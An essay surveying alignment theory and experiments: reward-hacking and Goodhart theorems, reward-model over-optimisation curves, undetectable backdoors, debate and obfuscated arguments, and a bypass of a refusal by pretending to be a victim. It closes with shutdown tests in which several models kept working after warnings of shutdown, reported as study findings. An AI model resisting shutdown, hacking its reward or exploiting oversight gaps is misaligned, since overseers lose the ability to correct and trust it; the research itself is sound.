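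The theorem assumes that people value every attribute, that the attributes compete for limited resources, and that a robot maximises a fixed proxy. It also assumes, roughly, that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The final outcome can then be arbitrarily bad if an attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough. In the table, nothing falls below zero, which limits the loss.

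Diminishing returns are usually why the condition on trade-offs holds. Suppose two attributes, a and b, have a sum that cannot exceed 0. If people value a + b, the robot can move any amount from b to a without loss. If they value 2 − e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ, each further unit of a adds less value and each further unit of b lost removes more. The value is 0 when both attributes are 0, but about −146 when a is 5 and b is −5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for guaranteed losses of any size.

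The theorem does not apply if the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, since every gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain. It also does not apply if people keep updating the proxy. A designer who stopped the recommender halfway would keep the total of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that regular updates can guarantee improvement up to a point, if the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can react. But whoever chooses each new proxy has to know which attributes matter most at that moment.

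### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true reward function. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and increasing the proxy reward by any method can never reduce the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. The proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, there are eight policies, and the proxy is unhackable. A policy can beat another on the proxy only by cleaning at least one more of the two counted rooms. That gains the owner at least 1, and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1, so the policy with the higher proxy score is never worse for the owner.

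The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. One policy cleans only the attic and scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90 per cent of the time, so it scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, although the second is better.

Skalse and colleagues proved that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if all stochastic policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum, Σ R(s, a) F(s, a), where F(s, a) counts how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Policies with equal true reward therefore lie on parallel flat surfaces in the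 space of these counts, as do policies with equal proxy reward. Unless the two sets of surfaces line up, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't prevent this, because small changes are still available.

For a finite set of policies, by contrast, every true reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, as long as the policies differ in what they do. The proof gradually alters the true reward function until two policies that it originally ranked differently are tied. But this construction requires the true reward function, and developers use a proxy because they don't have it.

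The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never produce either of them. For example, a reward for washing dishes ranks a policy that solves climate change too low, but this matters little because a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to learn that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker definition, which counts a proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse, by the true reward, than some base policy such as typical human driving. Imperfect proxies can be unhackable in this sense, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that proxies corrected by its method are.

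### How the size of rare errors decides the outcome

Neither theorem gives the odds that optimising a particular proxy will go wrong. Calculating those odds requires a description of the proxy's errors. Let V be the true value of an answer, E the error in measuring it, and U = V + E the proxy. Suppose V and E are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

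If an answer has a proxy score of u, V and E must add up to u. Since they have the same distribution, the expected value of each is u/2. Half of every gain in the proxy score is therefore real and half is error, so more optimisation always raises the expected V. In general, the real share is Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(E)), which is smaller for a noisier proxy. If V has a variance of 1 and E has a variance of 9, a tenth of each gain is real.

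If E has a heavier tail, very large errors are much more common. A standard example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. It looks like a bell curve in the middle, but the probability of exceeding x falls roughly as 1/x³. Such an error exceeds 10 about once in a thousand draws, compared with about once in 10²³ for a standard normal variable.

| Proxy score u | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, heavy-tailed error |
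|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

In the last column, the expected value peaks near a score of 3 and then falls back towards 0, the average of all answers. A score of 100 almost certainly belongs to an ordinary answer with a very large error, so selecting for such scores is no better than choosing an answer at random.

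*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for someone who accepts any answer that scores at least t. If V and E are independent and E's tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, the expected V returns to its average as t grows. If E's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the expected V grows without limit.

In RLHF, developers usually penalise the system for moving too far from the base model they started from. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the new model and the base model, respectively, give answer x. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof does not assume that V and E are independent.

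Suppose the base model gives an answer with an error of 10,000 with probability 10⁻¹², in line with the 1/x³ tail. A new policy gives that answer once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its average proxy reward is 10 points higher, but its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.001 × log(10⁹), or 0.02. With an error of a million, the policy could gain the same 10 points by giving the faulty answer once in 100,000 times, for a divergence of about 0.0003. Almost all answers would still be ordinary, so the true value would hardly change. If errors were normally distributed, an error of 10,000 would be so rare in the base model that giving that answer once in a thousand times would require a divergence of around 50,000.

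The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for word sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

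### When errors depend on the true value

If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, optimising against it should keep increasing true value. In experiments it often doesn't. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of true value.

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how much this matters. Quality, V, is standard normal. The proxy equals V when V is outside the range −1 to 1, and has a normal error with mean 0 when V is inside it. The proxy is therefore correct on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors, so expected V approaches a fixed limit instead of continuing to grow. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0. It should be 1, because the better mediocre answers need a slightly smaller error to reach the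 same score, but expected V still stops growing.

Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes as the proxy rises.

| Form | What happens |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades among the highest scores, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
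| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

Under this scheme, the example with two normal distributions is benign, and the one with the heavy tail is weak. The scheme develops an earlier one from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which distinguished useless from harmful over-optimisation and proved that the difference depends on the tail of the error.

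Majka and El-Mhamdi then dropped the assumption of independence. For normal distributions with mean 0, the expected V at a high score u is about u(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of V, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. They assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the expected V positive. Without that assumption, the expected V can fall as the proxy score rises, even though normal distributions have light tails. For example, if a = 1, b = 9 and c = −1.5, the expected V is −u/14. This could happen if raters liked padded answers and padding made answers less useful.

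In the second case, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. If the probability of an error above x is 1/x², the expected value of the goal among answers scoring above 100 is about 1/10,000 of its overall average. If that probability is 1/x⁴, a lighter tail, the expected value is about a hundred-millionth of the average. A lighter tail therefore makes the outcome worse here but better when errors are independent, so knowing the tail is not enough to predict the outcome.

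### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Measuring over-optimisation directly would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

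They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the original model is then log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gains in gold score fitted these formulas:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

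The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and its training data. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain would disappear at a divergence of 25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 200 billion.

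Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, and larger proxies allowed higher peak gold scores. This is the strongest evidence that over-optimisation follows regular laws. Two less expected results were that the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at the same divergence, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

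Independent normal errors cannot produce these curves, because with such errors the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

The experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for models that can. Frontier models are now far more capable, so this warning applies to them.

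### Later measurements and ways to delay the decline

The rise and fall also appears in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support the general shape of the curve more firmly than the exact formula.

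In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. They varied the number M of comparisons in the training data from 600 to 300,000 to measure how much the peak rises with M. The best gold score grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this fitted only slightly better than log M (R² of 0.992 and 0.990), but both fitted much better than √M or M. Their theory also implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow with log M, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

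One of their theorems resembles the Carnot limit. Suppose every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. Then no method can use M comparisons to raise the expected reward by more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). With 1,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the limit is about 2.5σ, so one could reject a claimed gain of 4σ without knowing how the method works. But the theorem assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about any other answer. Real reward models generalise from the answers they were trained on to similar ones, so the limit doesn't directly apply to them.

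The experiment by Aouad and colleagues also offers little guidance on how to avoid the decline. They found each peak from the gold scores, which a developer doesn't have, and their law describes the height of the peak but not the fall after it. They used no human labels and did not train the language model itself.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model delays the decline, but with shrinking returns. Gao and colleagues had derived that, if the constants stay the same in every round, splitting the optimisation into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from four rounds to eight then adds only as much as going from one to two. Combining several reward models also helps, but Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that it does not eliminate reward hacking.

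The optimisation method also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n sampling avoids the worst failure that Kwa and colleagues described for KL penalties. A policy that samples only n answers cannot make an extremely rare error common. The proof covers some heavy tails, but not those as heavy as 1/x³.

Other recent work tries to find the right n. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers problems with a correct answer. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers both follow normal distributions, with a higher average for correct answers but a wider spread for wrong ones. Taking the best of n answers helps at first. Eventually the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one, at roughly

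n\* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and the subscripts c and w stand for correct and wrong. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, n\* is about 3,000. If the standard deviations differ by 0.20, it is about 270,000. A small error in estimating the spreads therefore changes the turning point by a factor of 90, and one can't estimate them at all without knowing which answers are correct.

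*Whether or Where?* (2026) describes a rule that sets n from a held-out sample, and it too requires answers whose true quality is known. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead adapts the selection to the tail of the proxy's scores, which anyone can observe. But one can't tell from that tail how errors are related to true value, and Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples show that the outcome can depend on this relationship.

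### What is missing for a law

An engineer can measure the two temperatures needed to apply the Carnot limit before anybody builds the engine. A developer applying the results on tails would need the distribution of E, the difference between the proxy and the true value. Developers can measure it on a sample of answers that people have judged carefully, but optimisation favours answers too rare to appear in the sample. Ten thousand judged answers reveal little about errors that the base model makes once in a billion times, and a trained system may make those errors often.

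The measured curves do not solve this problem either. Researchers have to fit α and β again for each new proxy, using true scores, and the smooth trends in these constants hold only within a given experimental design. The amount of optimisation also has no common scale, whereas temperature means the same thing for every engine. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same result, so a limit established for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

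The effect of optimising a proxy may not follow a smooth curve. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tests nine faulty proxies in four environments. The true reward fell in five of the nine, and in some cases the agent's behaviour changed suddenly once it became capable enough, so measurements on weaker agents would not have given a developer much warning.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) nevertheless argues for treating Goodhart's law as a fundamental limit on general-purpose AI, though it notes that the results on tails are proven only for specific families of distributions. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe. They also find that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe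 and produces valuable results. But no theorem or fitted curve yet gives developers that amount in advance for a new system.

These results are strong enough to refute the claim that improving a proxy always improves the true goal. Suppose a company trains a tutoring chatbot on pupils' satisfaction ratings and argues that, because ratings correlate strongly with learning, any change that raises the ratings must also improve learning. Skalse and colleagues' theorem refutes this if the chatbot can follow any stochastic policy. Unless the ratings rank every policy exactly as learning does, some change in policy would raise the ratings and reduce learning, even if the two are strongly correlated.

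Now suppose the company has the chatbot write 16 answers to each question and show the pupil the one with the highest predicted rating. The company also tests pupils every month and goes back to showing the first answer if their results get worse. None of the theorems rules out this plan, because the company limits the optimisation and doesn't rely on the ratings alone. But they don't show that 16 is a safe number either. Judging the plan would require looking at the pupils' results and checking how well the monthly tests measure learning, since the tests are also a proxy.

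## Hardness results borrowed from cryptography and complexity theory

A developer who distrusts every proxy could try to judge a system's answers directly, but a person may need weeks to check a proof or program that the system wrote in minutes. Several researchers have used complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, to find out what an overseer with limited time can check. Some of their results have the same form as the proof about RSA signatures. They show that anyone who could do the overseer's job could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

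*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trained model can contain a deliberately planted flaw that no efficient test can detect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) shows that, under similar assumptions, for some models no external filter weaker than the model can reliably block harmful prompts and answers.

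### How these results differ from a cipher's security proof

RSA is secure only if its users choose the modulus N well. A random N would often be easy to start factoring, since half of all whole numbers are even. Users therefore make N by multiplying two large random primes, and specialists believe almost every N made this way is hard to factor.

The two results about models show only that somebody could build a bad model on purpose. They do not give the probability that ordinary training produces one. Even a deliberate attacker may not succeed. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who influences training only through the labels on the data cannot install a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to recover.

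In cryptography, hardness protects the user because an eavesdropper has to solve the hard problem. In these alignment results, the overseer has to solve it. A successful attack on the assumptions behind them would therefore be good news for overseers, whereas the attack on SIKE was bad news for anyone who relied on it.

If a company claims that its scanner efficiently finds every planted flaw in any model, one can treat this as a claim to have broken standard cryptography and doubt it before reading the details. The hardness results don't count against a scanner that looks for flaws ordinary training tends to produce.

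### Debate and the flaw that nobody can find

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for a second AI system to help overseers. The two systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge who has less computing power than either. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a single step, which calls a software library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, and the judge can check that without reading the rest of the program.

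Debates of this kind narrow a dispute quickly. Suppose Alice defends a calculation with a million steps, and in each round her opponent Bob says which half of the remaining steps contains the error. After 20 rounds, only one step is left. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge can settle far harder problems through debate than alone. But they assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half to choose.

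Real debaters have limited computing power, which makes obfuscated arguments possible. An obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate, even if both know it exists. Beth Barnes's 2020 account of the problem includes an example based on factoring. Suppose Alice claims that N, a 2,048-bit product of two secret primes, is prime. Bob can run a fast test that shows N isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice then divides the numbers from 2 to √N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N.

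Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but Bob would have to factor N to know which. If he guesses, he has one chance in ten of being right, and Alice then divides the range he picked into ten smaller ones. Since √N has more than 300 digits, he needs about 300 correct guesses in a row. Anyone can easily produce such cases by multiplying two random primes. In this respect the example is closer to cryptography than the results on planted flaws are.

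Researchers took this as a barrier because the judge cannot tell an obfuscated argument from a correct one, since Bob fails to point to a flaw in either case. If the judge then rules for Alice, she can win with false claims, but if the judge accepts Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, Bob can defeat true claims. Training rewards whatever wins, so it could teach debaters to obfuscate. Obfuscation had already emerged without prompting in Barnes's experiments. It also affects other methods that break a hard question into easier ones.

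Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published one way around the problem in 2024. Alice has to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, rather than the debaters breaking it up. For a large program, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. An honest debater can then win efficiently, but Alice loses the advantage of not having to spell out the whole argument.

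### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

The barrier depends on the rule that Bob has to point to the flaw. Prover–estimator debate drops this rule. Alice is the prover, and Bob, the estimator, only has to give probabilities.

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice gets a small bonus if his estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
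3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities imply that his earlier one was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction. Bob's score is the negative of hers.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they return to step 2. In the last round, they compare Bob's probability with a human judgement.

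Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 50 per cent and Alice says this is too low. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply 80 per cent, she gains 0.3 times the stake for that round. If they imply 30 per cent, she loses 0.2 times the stake.

Bob can now deal with the false claim that N is prime. He says that exactly one of the ten ranges, each equally likely, contains a factor, so each of Alice's subclaims is 90 per cent likely to be true. The subclaim she picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. In the next round he gives each of the ten smaller ranges a 99 per cent chance of containing no factor. To gain more than a little, Alice would have to find a range where he is badly wrong, but she can't locate the factor either.

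The same tactic can also defeat an honest Alice. Suppose N is prime and she uses the same ten ranges. If Bob falsely says that one of them contains a factor, each of his estimates is again off by only 0.1, and she gains little by exposing any of them. When an argument is this delicate, the debate cannot distinguish true claims from false ones and rejects both.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest Alice wins only if her argument is stable. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let M be the rule that combines them into an answer to the main claim. Now let z′ be a random set of answers in which each one is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε above zero,

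P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρε

For the ten ranges, ρ is 10. If exactly one subclaim is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, then ε is only 1/10 but the conclusion is certain to change. By contrast, suppose 8 of 12 studies found a drug effective, and the claim is that more than half did. Overturning that claim requires discrediting two of the eight. If each of the eight is equally likely to be discredited, ε is 1/4, so ρ is 4. With 1,200 studies in the same proportions ρ would still be 4, whereas with 1,200 ranges it would be 1,200.

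The main theorem covers a debate that breaks claims down d times. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however powerful Bob is. For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average to c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly. The computing power he needs, relative to hers, grows as 1/η². With ρ and d both 4, an honest Alice earns at least 1/1,024 and one who always lies earns at most η, so Bob must make η smaller than about 0.001 to ensure that lying earns less than honesty.

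The stake grows by a factor of ρ each round. Bob may lie consistently for several rounds, but eventually he has to contradict himself or face the human judgement, and Alice's gain in that round outweighs her earlier losses. The second part of the theorem doesn't require stability. An overseer who wrongly expects arguments to be stable may reject true claims, but a dishonest Alice still gains no advantage.

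### Stable arguments and trainable debaters

Nobody has worked out which important questions have stable arguments. A mathematical proof fails if any step fails, so long proofs tend to be unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write such proofs in a language a computer can check, and use prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. It is also unknown whether another form of debate could work without stability.

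The bound on Bob's computing power includes the factor q × 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about 1,500 for three subclaims and more than ten billion for ten. Bob may need less computing power than the bound allows, but the guarantee that his effort is comparable to Alice's is useful only when q is small. But the debate saves the most compared with checking the full argument when ρ is much smaller than q, which requires a larger q.

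A more basic difficulty is that the theorem shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which is infeasible because computing those answers would take exponentially long. Training might find a Bob who is good enough, but experiments would have to test that. This gap between what exists and what training produces makes the theorem less reassuring, just as it makes the results on planted flaws less worrying.

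The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes that the human judgement in the last round is correct, though people may make systematic errors. Alice might also hide information in her choice of subclaims. The main theorem in the first version contained an error that came from the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 revision.

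If factoring is hard, obfuscated arguments refute the claim that honesty always wins between debaters with equal computing power when Bob has to point to the flaw. Nobody had proved that every form of debate fails, and the later protocol avoids the problem by changing what Bob has to do.

### Agreement on many objectives

Overseers also have to communicate what they want, which takes time even with unlimited computing power. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) calculates how much N agents, both people and AI systems, must communicate to agree on M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state and exchange messages until, for each objective, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other, with probability above 1 − δ.

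Nayebi proved that some objectives and starting beliefs require at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits, whatever method the agents use. Like Shannon's theorem on perfect secrecy, this holds for agents with unlimited computing power and needs no hardness assumption.

In the hard cases that Nayebi constructs, each pair of agents needs at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits for each objective. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, this is log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. Five agents form ten pairs, so they need about 550 bits (69 bytes) to agree on ten objectives. A thousand agents with a thousand objectives need about 340 megabytes. The bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives or agents is extremely large, for example if every possible state of the world needs its own objective.

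The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), gives a stronger bound, on the order of M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)), where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a state, D is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and no feasible conversation would be long enough. But the bound covers only methods in which the agents first reconcile their initial beliefs in a particular way and each bit they exchange changes the relative likelihood of two states by at most a fixed factor.

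Nayebi also gives a method that always reaches agreement, in at most on the order of M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. For five agents and ten objectives, with the same ε and δ, the second term alone is about 80 trillion. The general lower bound for this case is a few hundred bits, so the two bounds are too far apart to give much idea of how long such a group would need.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that developers should aim for agreement on a small set of objectives. This advice is sensible, but the theorem supports it only if human values require a vast number of separate objectives, which nobody has shown. The theorem rules out any method claimed to bring any group to agreement using a fixed number of bits regardless of the number of objectives, but it is no obstacle to a coding assistant with ten objectives. Agreement also isn't sufficient for alignment,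 because agents can agree on a mistaken estimate.

### Advice that anyone can read

Even an AI system that correctly models what its developers want may be unable to identify who is asking. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they said they feared a coworker would do this to them, it listed the tactics to expect. A user who wants to upset a coworker can therefore get a list of tactics by claiming to be the potential target.

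Mattsson and colleagues examined whether a sufficiently clever adviser could avoid this problem. In their model, a defender and an attacker play a game in which whatever one gains the other loses. Both know the rules, but they may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. An AI system with no such limit gives advice. They proved that these three conditions cannot all hold:

- Maximal helpfulness: in every game, the advice enables the defender to compute her best strategy.
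- Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the advice does not enable the attacker to compute his.
- No situational awareness: both players receive the same advice and can interpret it.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can and can also solve systems of linear equations. It covers almost all games, excluding only those with certain coincidental ties.

A small game shows how to compute the attacker's best strategy from the defender's. A guard can watch either a warehouse or an office. An attack does 3 units of damage at the warehouse if it is unwatched, 1 at the office if it is unwatched, and none at a watched building. The guard should watch the warehouse three quarters of the time, because the expected damage is then 0.75 at either building. Since her best strategy uses both options, the attacker chooses his probability x of attacking the warehouse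 so that the expected damage is the same whichever building she watches. It is 1 − x if she watches the warehouse and 3x if she watches the office, so x is 1/4. In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding out which ones to use. If the defender's best strategy is given as advice, it identifies them, and only linear equations remain to be solved.

The trade-off comes from the advice only if the attacker could not have found his strategy without it. For these games, that depends on an unproved assumption about which problems many processors can solve quickly in parallel. This protection is weaker than a cipher's, since ordinary software can solve quite large games of this type.

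Mattsson and colleagues therefore give a second version based on the more familiar assumption that P differs from NP. The defender splits resources of different strengths between two targets. The attacker should choose the first target two thirds of the time if the resources can be split into two groups of equal total strength, and half the time if they can't. With strengths 2, 3, 4 and 5, an equal split is easy to find (2 + 5 = 3 + 4). The defender's best strategy shows whether an equal split exists, and nobody knows a method for determining this that is fast for every large set of strengths. This is again a worst-case result, and many large sets are easy.

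Public advice can also fail when computing power doesn't matter. Suppose a treasure is in one of two places, and a defender and her opponent each search one. If only one of them finds it, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise, they get ½ each. Without advice, each player expects ½. If the AI system tells only the defender where the treasure is, she expects ¾. If it tells both players, each gets ½, so the advice doesn't help her.

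In other games, partial disclosure helps. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely states. In two of them only the defender's choice affects the result, and in the other two only the attacker's does. The defender averages ½ whether every state is revealed or none is. Revealing the state only when her choice matters raises her average to ¾. But finding the best disclosure can be NP-hard.

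When the players' interests are not completely opposed, a well-meaning adviser can even leave the defender worse off. Suppose the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who doesn't know which makes a minor attack that gives her a payoff of 2. A helpful AI system will announce that she is strong whenever this is true, because the attacker then leaves her alone and she gets 3. But when the system is silent, the attacker can infer that she is weak and makes a major attack, which gives her −10. Her average payoff is then −3.5, and she would do better if the system could commit to staying silent.

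Suppose a company claims that its public chatbot, without checking who is asking, always gives defenders the best strategy in such contests but sometimes keeps attackers from finding theirs. The theorem is enough to reject this claim, however capable the chatbot is. It does not rule out a chatbot that gives slightly worse advice, and the version about computing power does not show how much harm that would prevent.

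The theorem also doesn't apply if the company can tell defenders from attackers. Developers already restrict early access to some frontier models to vetted organisations, and a chatbot could ask follow-up questions that a real victim would find easier to answer. An attacker can invent a history or behave well for several conversations, so these checks work only if pretending is more trouble than the advice is worth to him.

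## What experiments and incidents on real systems show

A no-go result could also come from observation. Physicists relied on the second law of thermodynamics before they could derive it from the statistics of molecules, because nobody had built an engine that violated it. Alignment would have a similar empirical law if some failure appeared in every capable AI system and no training or instruction removed it. Researchers have tested real systems for several failures and found all of them, but the rates vary between models and often fall steeply when a few words of the instructions change.

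### Shutdown tests and the wording of instructions

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some language models sabotage their own shutdown. Thorstad describes a larger follow-up in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

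When the prompt also told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Also telling Grok 4 to shut down even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate only to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, with 1,000 runs for each wording. Their measure was stricter, since the model failed if it did anything except run the command immediately, even if it only tried to save its answers first. In the clearest wording, they told the model to keep running the command and said that shutdown took precedence over every other instruction. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini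 complied in all 500 of theirs.

In October 2026 the Chinese organisation Fangcun AI found the same sensitivity to wording in a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*. The table gives the rates from the three groups, but Google DeepMind's are not directly comparable with the others because it used a stricter measure.

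| Model | Tested by | Warning only | Told to allow shutdown | Told that shutdown comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Palisade | 88–95% | 0% | – |
| o3 | Palisade | 88–95% | 2% | – |
| Grok 4 | Palisade | 88–95% | 72% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 93% | 16% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Fangcun AI | 39% | 2.56% | – |

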